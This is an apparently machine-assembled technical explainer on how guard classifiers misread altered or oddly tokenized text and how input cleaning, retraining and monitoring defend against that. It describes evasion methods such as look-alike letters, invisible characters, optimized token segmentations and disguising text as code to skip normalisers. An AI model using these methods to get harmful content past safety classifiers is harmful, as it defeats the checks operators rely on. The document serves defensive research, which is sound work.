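# Defending guard models against tokenization tricks: input cleaning, retraining and log monitoring

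## How guard models read text and why segmentation can mislead them

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether text is harmful or manipulative before it is passed on. In chatbots and similar products, one guard may screen what users send to a large language model, and another may screen what the model writes back. The same kind of classifier can screen messages meant for people. The target is the language model or person that receives the text the guard has cleared.

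Before a guard model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The guard receives only the resulting sequence. Most texts can be split in many ways, and a small spelling change can alter the split considerably. The guard may then miss content that the target model can still interpret. Developers can clean the text first, control how the tokenizer splits it, retrain the guard on altered inputs, watch for requests with odd token statistics, or search their logs afterwards. The right defense depends on what went wrong between the text and the guard's verdict.

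### From text to verdict

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a request guard evaluates the user's latest message before the main model generates anything, and a response guard evaluates the reply before delivery. The guard only returns a verdict, and the application around it determines whether to block, refuse or rewrite. The operator must also choose whether the system lets all traffic through when the guard is down (fail-open) or stops all of it (fail-closed). Because the guard is a separate model, its developers can update it without changing the assistant, but the two models may interpret the same text differently.

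A guard on the output side is useful because some harmful replies come from requests that look acceptable, as Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0*. It also helps because the main model's context often holds web pages, documents and tool outputs that the user didn't write, and a guard can only judge what the application passes to it.

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, lay out the path from text to verdict for a small guard of 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tokenizer cuts the text and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The layers of the network then revise every vector in light of all the others, which is how "bank" can end up with one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Last, a small classifier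 computes a raw score $s$ for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities. With the two labels safe and unsafe, this gives

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{s_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{s_{\text{safe}}}}$$

and the guard flags the text when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ reaches a threshold. Picking the more probable of two labels amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, a friendly greeting scores 0.001 and an open attempt to override the model's instructions scores 1.000. Real traffic fills the space between.

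A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the guard model processes it, so the model doesn't receive the spelling. A whole word and its pieces have separate rows in the model's lookup table, and any connection between them has to be learned in training.

### Small encoders and generative guards

Zaratiana and colleagues' guard is an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once, in both directions, and returns scores. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (2025) is also an encoder. According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card, it has either 86 million or 22 million parameters, classifies text as "benign" or "malicious", and takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts must be split into segments. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) presents another family of encoders as a middle tier between narrow classifiers and large generative moderators.

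Generative guards are built on the kind of model that powers a chatbot, and they write their verdict as text. Llama Guard 4, also from Meta, has 12 billion parameters. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that unsafe content violates, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page. A table in *TRACE* (2026) lists it with three other guards from 2025, namely Qwen3Guard (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), NemotronGuard (8 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), and with YuFeng-XGuard from 2026 (0.6 and 8 billion). Gpt-oss-safeguard also comes in a 120-billion-parameter version and applies a written policy that the operator can change without retraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety*.

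A guard model that writes its verdict as text still yields a score. For the older Llama Guard 3, the probability of the first generated token serves as the probability of "unsafe", and the operator applies a threshold to it, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page. Lenin and colleagues combine the two designs by putting a scoring layer on a generative model and scoring every token of a reply as it streams out. They stop the stream when a single token scores at least 0.975 or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

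Encoders usually need much less compute than generative guards. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) measured a median latency of 3.6 milliseconds for a 150-million-parameter encoder and 718 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4, both on one eight-GPU machine at their best batch size. Much of that gap presumably comes from size, since Llama Guard 4 is eighty times larger. Oblakov and colleagues' own guard, a generative model with 0.6 billion parameters that emits exactly one token, took 14.3 milliseconds on their setup.

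The cost of running each guard determines which one reads the text first. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its slow reasoning guard will assess, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) recommends a similar sequence of guards because a single guard is a single point of failure. This arrangement helps with texts that the first guard scores as borderline, but if the small guard scores a manipulated text as clearly harmless, the larger one may never receive it.

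A larger guard doesn't necessarily catch more. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* found the highest detection rate, 83.97%, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard, while the 12-billion Llama Guard and the 20-billion gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75% of unsafe content. That comparison used ordinary harmful text without any tricks.

### One text, many segmentations

A segmentation is one particular way of cutting a text into tokens. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate the idea with the word "revolution" and a toy vocabulary that contains the 26 letters plus the entries "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". Three of the possible cuts are:

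- revolution (one token)
- re | v | ol | ution (four tokens)
- r | e | v | o | l | u | t | i | o | n (ten tokens)

Each of these gives the same ten letters when its pieces are joined. The valid segmentations of a text $x$ form the set $\mathcal{T}(x) = \{t : \mathrm{decode}(t) = x\}$, where decoding means joining the tokens.

A tokenizer normally produces one member of this set, the canonical tokenization, which for "revolution" is the single token. Every other member is a non-canonical tokenization. Byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and Unigram are common rules for producing the canonical one. The toy vocabulary allows nine segmentations of the word: the whole word, plus eight combinations from either splitting or keeping each of "re", "ol" and "ution". If every run of letters were in the vocabulary, each of the nine gaps between letters could be cut or not, giving $2^9 = 512$ segmentations.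 Because the choices multiply across words, the number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models train almost entirely on canonical tokenizations.

### Altered text and altered tokens

Two different things can now go wrong, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

In the first problem, someone changes the text. For example, a writer might swap two letters and type "revolutoin". The toy vocabulary has no entry for that, so its tokenizer needs at least eight pieces: re, v, ol and five single letters. A person hardly notices the slip, but the guard no longer receives the one token it had learned to associate with the word. The tokenizer has worked normally, since the eight pieces are the canonical tokenization of the altered text. Oblakov and colleagues list the usual alterations: transliteration, typing on the wrong keyboard layout, replaced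 characters, random capitals and inserted symbols. Meta adds inserted whitespace. Anyone who can type can make these changes, and many people make some of them by accident.

In the second problem, the characters of the text are unchanged, but the text arrives as a non-canonical token sequence. Nobody can send such a sequence through an ordinary chat window, because the application takes in characters and runs its own tokenizer on them. The sender needs token-level access, meaning the ability to submit token numbers directly. People who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) on their own machine have this access, and so does anyone using an interface that accepts token numbers. Non-canonical sequences can also have innocent causes. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, note that developers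 who prune or replace a tokenizer after training will give the model token splits it was not trained on.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, put the distinction into a formula. An input to a model is a pair, a text $x$ and a token sequence $t$, with probability

$$P(x, t) = P(x)\,P(t \mid x).$$

Altering the text makes the first factor small because the string is unusual, though the tokenizer splits it normally. Altering only the tokens makes the second factor small because the string is ordinary but split in a way the tokenizer would never produce. Decoding the tokens and encoding them again repairs altered tokens, since re-encoding always produces the canonical split, but it leaves a misspelling like "revolutoin" unchanged. To handle altered text, a defender has to change it back or train the guard on similar text.

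The two problems also tend to mislead different parts of the system. When the application gives the guard plain text, the guard reads a canonical sequence whatever tokens the target receives, so an odd segmentation mainly threatens the target's own training to refuse. Wolf and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model, OLMo-2, on 200 harmful requests. With canonical tokens and correct spelling, none of the requests drew an unsafe answer when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the text was unchanged but a search program had picked a segmentation to draw unsafe answers, 40% did. With canonical tokens and eight random character substitutions per request, 19.5% did. Either problem can therefore weaken a model that refuses reliably under normal conditions, but the figures don't show which problem is worse, because the segmentations were optimized and the substitutions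 were random.

### Why the target may understand what the guard misses

Getting past a guard helps an attacker only if the target model can still interpret the text. Language models are surprisingly good at this, even when the text is split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks, including school mathematics, trivia and common-sense questions. It presented the questions in two non-canonical segmentations, one random and finer than the canonical one, the other character by character. It measured retention, which is the score under the non-canonical segmentation as a share of the normal score.

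The best model, Qwen-2.5-7B, kept 93.4% of its performance under random segmentation and 90.8% at character level. People usually quote these figures, but other models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Finer segmentation generally causes larger losses. Results also varied widely around these averages. Character-level input did not lower Qwen's score on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, but it reduced the model's score on a set of pronoun puzzles by more than a third.

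Zheng and colleagues studied only the second problem, using harmless text with its spelling unchanged. They argue that models perceive an odd segmentation as text full of misspellings, which would connect this problem to that of altered spelling. Wolf and colleagues found some support for this. After they trained OLMo-2 to behave consistently across segmentations, the share of unsafe answers under random character substitutions also fell, from 19.5% to 1% or less, although the training contained no misspelled text.

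So the target model often interprets text correctly even when it is segmented unusually. The guard might not, because it can differ from the target in tokenizer, size and training, though the evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

If a guard and its target use tokenizers with different vocabularies, they will split the same altered word in different places, so a piece that carries the meaning may survive in the target's tokens but not in the guard's. A human target has no tokenizer and reads the shapes on the screen. *PGuard* (2026) uses the term "native guards" for guards that take their signal from inside the protected model instead of running a separate one. These guards avoid the mismatch because they receive the same tokens as the target.

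The effect of a guard's size is unclear. A guard with 86 million parameters presumably has less general knowledge of spelling than a target a hundred or more times as large. Zheng and colleagues found that their more accurate models were also more tolerant, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) reports the same tendency across several model families. But Zheng's three models are all about the same size, so that result links tolerance to quality rather than size. Oblakov and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3Guard on the same Russian requests, with and without alterations. The 0.6-billion-parameter guard missed 14% of harmful requests in clean form and 21% in altered form, the 4-billion guard 9% and 18%, and the 8-billion guard 8% and 15%. The larger guards missed fewer requests in both forms, but the alterations raised the miss rate by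 seven to nine points at every size, which suggests that larger guards are not much harder to confuse.

Training, the last of the three, looks like the most important. Zheng and colleagues compared models at different stages of development and found that the tolerance arises in instruction tuning. Models that have only been pretrained seem to get the gist of an oddly cut prompt, but they imitate its apparent misspellings and drift into nonsense. Instruction-tuned models answer fluently, apparently because they treat the user's message and their own reply as separate turns. An encoder guard never goes through instruction tuning. It learns to map canonically cut text to a label, and its training doesn't reward it for giving the same label to a different cut unless its developers deliberately add such examples. Zheng and colleagues tested no classifiers, so this is an inference about guards.

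Wolf and colleagues also trained two probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on canonically segmented prompts. One probe separated harmful from benign requests, and the other identified the topic. The first probe classified every harmful request correctly when the text was segmented canonically. Its accuracy on harmful requests fell to 60% under random segmentation and to 32% under segmentations chosen by search. The search harmed the topic probe's performance no more than random segmentation of the same fineness did. A model can therefore still register what a text is about after its internal signal that the request is harmful has faded, and a guard model depends on that signal.

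The target model's tolerance for unusual segmentation also has limits. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the random-segmentation test in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. English was among the more stable languages. The Llama and Qwen models scored almost the same on canonical text (63.9 and 64.7), so general ability cannot explain why Llama lost about twice as much. An attacker who writes in a language that the tokenizer already cuts into small pieces may confuse the target as well as the guard.

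### Counting misses and false alarms

A miss is a harmful text that the guard passes, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard by applying eight fixed alterations to each of 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, then scoring the results along with a larger set of clean requests.

| Requests | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, passed | Harmless, flagged |
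|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 331 | 14 | 4,165 | 69 |
| Altered | 2,417 | 339 | 3,099 | 500 |

The miss rate, the share of harmful requests that go unflagged, rises from 4.1% (14 of 345) for clean text to 12.3% (339 of 2,756) for altered text. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged, rises from 1.6% to 13.9%. Part of this second increase is an artefact, because the clean row contains many easy requests that nobody altered. On the 450 harmless originals alone, the rate was already 5.3%. Even so, alteration clearly increases both kinds of error.

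Changing the segmentation does not always push a guard's score towards "safe". In the same tests, Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the clean harmful requests but only 16% of the altered ones, while its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. The unusual text apparently made this guard more likely to flag any request, harmful or not. A defender who counted only misses would see an improvement and overlook the rise in false positives.

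The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past a defence, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. If each altered request in the table is one attempt and each wrong "safe" is a success, the rate equals the miss rate, 12.3%. An attacker who can try all eight alterations of a request and needs only one to pass has a much higher chance of success. If the eight tries were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be $1 - 0.877^8$, about 65%. They are surely not independent, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. Wolf and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the target gives an unsafe answer, which is a stricter test than a wrong verdict from a guard.

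All of these rates depend on the operating point, the score threshold at which the operator runs the guard. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. The area under the curve, a common summary figure, averages over all thresholds, so it can hide large differences at a particular one. Meta's first Prompt Guard scores 0.987 on this measure and its successor 0.998. But when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless prompts are flagged, the first model catches 21.2% of attacks on Meta's private English benchmark and the second catches 97.5%.

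Even if a guard wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests, most of its flags can be wrong. In a million requests, a thousand of them malicious, a guard with the newer model's rates would catch 975 malicious requests and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in eleven would be right. Operators of busy services therefore raise the threshold, and each increase makes it easier for an altered text to score below it. The right threshold also depends on the traffic. Oblakov and colleagues' guard wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean requests, but 56% of the harmless replies in a small set of role-play conversations that they had held back until the end.

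### What an attacker may know or control

Any claim that a defence works assumes something about the attacker, and four situations cover most of what matters.

The weakest attacker has the same access as an ordinary user of a chat service, and can only alter the text they send and see whether the guard model blocks it. Each attempt requires a new request, which leaves a record that the operator can examine.

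The second problem arises when an attacker can control token IDs directly. Whether they can depends on how the developers built the interface, not on how much the attacker knows about the guard. If the operator accepts only text, outsiders don't have this control.

An attacker who can see the guard's scores can tell whether each change to a text helped. If the score drops from 0.71 to 0.64, for example, the attacker can keep that change and build on it. A refusal without a score shows only which side of the threshold the text fell on. Operators seldom have a good reason to return scores to users.

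An attacker is in the strongest position with an open-weight copy of the guard itself. Prompt Guard 2, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and most of the other guards named above are free to download, and anyone with a copy can compute unlimited scores and gradients. The attacker can test privately and send only the version that works, so the failed attempts don't appear in the operator's logs. However, a copy doesn't give the attacker token-level access to the deployed system, and it doesn't reveal the operator's chosen threshold or any cleaning applied to the text before the guard reads it.

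Published figures rarely cover adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Oblakov and colleagues say that they fixed all their alterations in advance, without access to the model's gradients, and did not test adaptive attacks against the weights they released. Meta's model card lists adaptive attacks among Prompt Guard 2's limitations. The 12.3% in the table above is therefore the miss rate for attacks that were not tailored to that particular guard.

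## Normalising the text before the guard sees it

The most direct defence against altered text is to restore it before the tokenizer runs. Text normalisation does this by rewriting characters into a standard form. If someone has put an invisible character in the middle of "revolution", or replaced its first "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, a normaliser can restore the plain word. Developers can add this step without retraining anything, and it takes very little computing time. Normalisation doesn't fix altered tokens, which the application has to decode and encode again.

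Every rule in a normaliser also changes some text nobody has tampered with. A rule that works well on English chat may garble Persian, a maths question or a line of code, so developers have to check each rule against the languages and kinds of text their guard will receive.

### Unicode normalisation forms

Unicode assigns a number to every character and often provides several ways to write what a reader would call one character. "Ç" can be a single character, or a C followed by a separate cedilla that attaches to it. The two look identical but may produce different tokens. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), also known as UAX #15, defines four standard forms, two of which matter most here.

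NFC (Normalization Form C) merges only sequences that represent the same character and should look the same, such as the two versions of Ç. NFKC also merges variants that look different but share a core meaning. For example, it turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, the single-character ligature "ﬁ" into "fi", and "¼" into "1/4". NFKC is more useful against tampering because it maps Unicode's many stylised copies of the Latin alphabet back to plain letters.

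But NFKC also turns "2⁵" into "25", so it can change a maths question and its answer. The Unicode Consortium warns that this form "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting text to upper case, which helps a program identify core meanings but isn't always appropriate. It is sensible to apply NFC to everything and NFKC only to a copy that goes to the guard. NFC takes very little computation because plain ASCII text (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) never changes under any of the forms, and a quick test can confirm that most other text is already in NFC.

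Joining two normalised strings can produce a string that isn't normalised, because an accent at the start of the second may attach to the last letter of the first. An application that builds a prompt from a user's message, a web page and a tool's output should therefore normalise the assembled text as well as the parts. An old software library also can't normalise characters that Unicode added after the library's release. ICU, a library that many companies use, moved to Unicode 18 in October, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

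### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters have no visible shape of their own, such as the zero-width space, the soft hyphen, marks that set the direction of text, and two "joiners" that control whether neighbouring letters connect. Inserting one of these in the middle of a word stops the tokenizer from matching the whole word, but a human reader notices nothing.

The simplest rule is to delete every character in Unicode's "format" category. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a detector of AI-written text. The paper covers only English, where the rule does little harm.

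In other languages the joiners carry meaning. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2025) gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "names" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" has an unacceptable shape without its joiner. Many emoji also depend on joiners. The woman technologist emoji consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and removing the joiner leaves two separate emoji.

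A better rule depends on the neighbouring characters. The Unicode Consortium lists the contexts in which a joiner normally changes what the reader sees, for example between two Arabic-script letters that would otherwise connect, and recommends allowing joiners only there. It wrote these rules for identifiers such as domain names and user names, so anyone who applies them to running text should test them on real writing in the languages concerned. The rules also allow some joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, and most of the other Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without it. A cruder alternative is to delete joiners only between Latin letters, where ordinary writing has no use for them.

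### Look-alike letters

Neither NFC nor NFKC changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters that look alike. A normaliser therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes. The best-known table accompanies UTS #39 and maps about 6,565 characters, according to the blogger paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The current edition of the standard is version 18, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The Consortium's notice for that update, *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), describes only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text, so the procedures of the 2025 edition should still hold.

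UTS #39 uses the table to compute a "skeleton" for a string. The algorithm separates letters from their accents, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group, and separates the accents again. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. A website can use this to check whether a new user name imitates an existing one.

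Skeletons are unsuitable input for a guard. In the Unicode Consortium's own worked example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case L. The table also replaces "m" with "rn", a mapping that one project removed to reduce false positives, according to paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*. "Modern" would become "rnodern", which probably never appeared in a guard's training data, so the cleaning would cause the fragmentation it was supposed to repair. The Unicode Consortium doesn't intend skeletons for display and likens them to hash codes, which programs compare. Guard developers are better off with a smaller table that maps characters only to letters their guard was trained on. Mady and colleagues use a curated table that covers Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised Latin characters.

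Even a small table damages text that is really in Cyrillic or Greek. For example, a table that replaces р, у and а with Latin lookalikes but leaves к unchanged turns the Russian word "рука" ("hand") into a mix of three Latin letters and one Cyrillic letter. A guard that handled the original word well may now misread it, and a guard that treats mixed alphabets as suspicious may flag it.

Folding look-alikes only inside words that mix alphabets can limit the damage. UTS #39 has a test for this. Each character belongs to one or more scripts, and a string is "mixed-script" if no single script covers all of its characters. An English word with one Cyrillic letter is therefore repaired, and "Рука" is left unchanged. The test misses English-looking words made up entirely of Cyrillic letters, because it accepts them as ordinary Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium also describes a search for these words,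 but warns that it tends to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

### Spacing, repetition and symbols

The remaining steps deal with alterations that use ordinary characters. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) added three of these steps, along with look-alike folding, to a Polish safety classifier.

Spacing repair joins runs of single letters, so "h e l l o" becomes "hello". Word boundaries can be ambiguous, since "n o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here", and the initials in "J R R Tolkien" should stay apart. Repeated-character collapse shortens words like "sooooo". Reducing every run to one letter would turn "good" into "god", so it's safer to shorten only runs of three or more. Symbol reversal changes "gr33t" into "greet", but without limits it also changes "mp3" into "mpe".

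These rules would corrupt web addresses, email addresses and numbers, so Górski and colleagues exempt them. Code needs the same protection because its spaces, repeated characters and digits have meaning. The usual method is to mark the protected stretches, apply the rules to everything else, and then put the protected stretches back. An attacker can exploit the exemption by formatting altered text to look like a web address or a block of code. The normaliser then skips the text, and the target may still be able to read it.

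### Idempotence and the order of the steps

A normaliser $n$ is idempotent if a second run changes nothing:

$$n(n(x)) = n(x).$$

The Unicode normalisation forms and the UTS #39 skeleton both have this property, but a pipeline can lack it even when each of its steps has it. For example, a pipeline might first shorten any run of three or more identical letters to two, then remove invisible characters. If the input is "soo·oo", where the dot stands for an invisible character, the first step finds two separate pairs and leaves them alone, and the second step produces "soooo". A second run of the pipeline would shorten this to "soo". With the steps in the opposite order, the first run already gives "soo".

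Other components may normalise the text again after the guard has scored it. If the guard scores $n(x)$ and a later program passes $n(n(x))$ to the target, the target receives text the guard never scored whenever the two differ. Developers can test for this by running the normaliser twice over a large sample of traffic and comparing the outputs. They can also repeat the normalisation until the text stops changing, with a limit on the number of rounds in case it never does.

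The order of the steps can change the result even when the pipeline is idempotent. paultendo found that the look-alike table and NFKC give different results for 31 characters. For example, NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into "s", while the look-alike table treats it as "f", so "ſame" becomes "same" or "fame" depending on which step runs first. Lower-casing causes a similar conflict. The Greek capital eta looks like an H, but its lower-case form looks more like an n, so a program that lower-cases first loses the resemblance to H. paultendo quotes one project's developers, who compute skeletons before converting case for this reason.

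There is no single correct order for the cleaning steps, but some should come before others. Removing invisible characters should come early, because they hide patterns from every later rule. Spacing repair should come before symbol reversal. In "h 3 l l o" the 3 stands alone, so a rule that protects numbers will leave it unchanged, but once the spacing is repaired to give "h3llo", the 3 is clearly part of a word.

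### What cleaning gained in a Polish classifier

Górski and colleagues tested their normaliser on 520 adversarial Polish prompts. They altered all the prompts in six ways and ran their classifier on each altered set with and without the normaliser. The classifier is a small encoder with 124 million parameters that assigns up to five labels: hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

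They report macro F1 and the share of individual label decisions that differ from those on the unaltered prompts. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, and macro F1 is its unweighted average over the five labels. On unaltered text, macro F1 was 0.496.

| Alteration | Macro F1, no cleaning | Macro F1, cleaned | Changed decisions, no cleaning | Changed decisions, cleaned |
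|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, cleaning recovered about three quarters of the lost macro F1 and prevented two thirds of the changed decisions. Out of 2,600 decisions per alteration (520 prompts with five labels each), the average number that changed fell from roughly 226 to 78. The normaliser reversed look-alike letters completely. It was designed to ignore missing accents, because restoring them requires guesswork. The Polish word "laska" ("cane") could be correct as written, or it could be "łaska" ("grace") without its stroke. A real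 attacker has no reason to use just one alteration, and cleaning recovered only about half of the loss when several were combined.

Górski and colleagues call the experiment "a partly closed loop". They generated the alterations and reversed them with rules written for those alterations, so the results don't show how well the normaliser would work against an adaptive attacker. Three of the six alterations (look-alikes, symbols and missing accents) had also appeared in the classifier's training data. That probably explains why, without cleaning, look-alikes and missing accents did so little damage, while repeated characters, which weren't in the training data, did the most damage.

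The macro F1 figures are also rather noisy, because the vulgar label has only four positive examples in the benchmark's test portion but counts for a fifth of the average. The share of changed decisions is steadier, though a changed decision isn't necessarily wrong.

A more serious gap is that all 520 prompts are harmful, so the experiment can't show whether cleaning makes the classifier flag more harmless text. This matters because, at the same kind of operating point, the classifier already wrongly flagged 57.8% of the unaltered harmless texts in one Polish benchmark and 85.5% in another.

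### Cleaning at inference and in the training data

Cleaning a text before the guard reads it may help, but Mady and colleagues found that cleaning the training data in the same way can backfire. Their detector separates AI-written from human-written text, which isn't a guard's task, but it is an encoder with a subword tokenizer and has the same weakness. Look-alike letters multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 to 4.1 in the three encoders they compared.

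They trained one version of the detector on raw text and another on normalised text, then tested each version on both kinds. The training corpus held 1.55 million texts, about a third of them from RAID, a benchmark that contains the same articles in clean and altered versions. They tested on RAID's hidden set of 672,000 texts. The table gives the percentage of AI-written texts that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

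| Training text | Text at inference | All texts | Unaltered | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5 | 95.3 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

For a detector trained on raw text, cleaning at inference raised detection from 85.8% to 97.0% on look-alike characters and from 73.8% to 97.0% on zero-width spaces. This matches the rate on unaltered text, because normalisation restores the original exactly. A headline comparison of 11% with 97% changes both the training data and the inference step, so it does not isolate the effect of cleaning at inference.

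Normalising the training corpus turned the altered articles back into copies of the clean ones, and deduplication then deleted them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was therefore trained without altered texts and had not learned to recognise any that arrived uncleaned. This is the most important row of the table for an operator. If a guard's developers trained it on cleaned text, anything that lets text skip cleaning, such as a new interface or a failed library update, could cut detection of a simple trick from 95% to 11%.

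The case for raw training is weaker when the cleaning step never fails, because the advantage is then only about two points overall (96.6 against 94.5). Mady and colleagues trained each version only once, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by as much as 10.7 points on this measure. They also removed duplicates when they normalised the training data, so the detectors trained on normalised data were trained on fewer texts. Raw training is still the safer choice, since it has little downside and gives some protection if the cleaning fails.

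The benefit was limited to these two alterations. RAID has twelve categories, including the unaltered texts, and cleaning at inference lowered detection in nine of them by 0.09 to 0.24 points. Paraphrased texts remained the hardest to detect, at 89.6%. Mady and colleagues saw the same pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with no trained classifier. With cleaning, its area under the curve rose from 0.683 to 0.873 on look-alikes and from 0.604 to 0.875 on zero-width spaces, and barely changed on the other categories. The repair therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, and I expect guards to benefit on the same two alterations, though perhaps by different amounts.

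### Stability against fidelity

None of these rules corrects an ordinary typo such as "revolutoin". Correcting spelling is harder than folding look-alike characters, because a misspelled word may have several plausible originals. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) shows what a normaliser must give up to guarantee protection against typos.

Their method sorts words into clusters and replaces each word with a code for its cluster. The classifier $g$ receives only the encoded sentence $\alpha(x)$. If a misspelled sentence $x'$ has the same encoding as the original, the verdict cannot change:

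$$\alpha(x') = \alpha(x) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\alpha(x')) = g(\alpha(x)).$$

Stability means that the misspelled versions of a sentence lead to few different encodings. Fidelity means that the encodings keep enough information for the classifier to do its job. There is a trade-off between the two. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but leave the classifier nothing to work with, while giving every string its own code would keep all the information but offer no protection against misspellings. Clusters also tend to grow by chains. "Cold" is one letter from "cord", and "cord" is one letter from "card", so a rule that always groups such neighbours gives all three the same code. Jones and colleagues also tried smaller clusters, which give up some stability to keep more words distinct.

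Because each sentence has few possible encodings, a program can check the classifier's answer on every one. Across six language-understanding tasks, a BERT classifier using these encodings was right under every typo in the defined family for an average of 71.3% of examples. An earlier defence based on a spelling corrector scored 35.3% against a simple attack. The encodings lower accuracy on correctly spelled text, because the classifier can no longer distinguish words within a cluster. In a guard, a cluster that held both a harmless and a harmful word would produce misses or false positives. The guarantee also covers only the defined family of typos. The normalisers in current guards are mostly sets of hand-written rules, which damage less text but offer no such guarantee.

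### Which text the target should receive

Once the guard has approved a message, the application can forward either the original or the cleaned version to the target. Forwarding the original preserves what the user wrote, including the exponent in "2⁵" and the joiners in Persian, but the target then receives text that the guard hasn't checked. If the normaliser garbles a harmful passage into something harmless, the guard will approve it and the target will receive the harmful original.

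Forwarding the cleaned text closes this gap and also removes hidden characters that a language model might interpret. But it also leads to wrong answers to maths questions, breaks code and damages names. This damage would be hardest to justify in messages between people, who expect their words to arrive unchanged.

A reasonable compromise is to apply only the mildest rules to the text that the application forwards to the target. The application can convert this text to NFC and remove invisible characters that serve no purpose in their context, because readers should see no difference. Steps that lose more information, such as NFKC, look-alike folding and symbol reversal, would apply only to the guard's copy. The guard and the target would then receive different texts, so the guard should also check the forwarded version.

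The guard can score both versions and keep the higher score:

$$s_{\text{both}}(x) = \max\{s(x),\, s(n(x))\}.$$

At a fixed threshold, this catches everything that either score would catch alone. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) prove the corresponding property for a scanner that protects AI shopping agents. The scanner runs several checks on a merchant's text and acts on the most severe result, so adding a check can never cancel a block.

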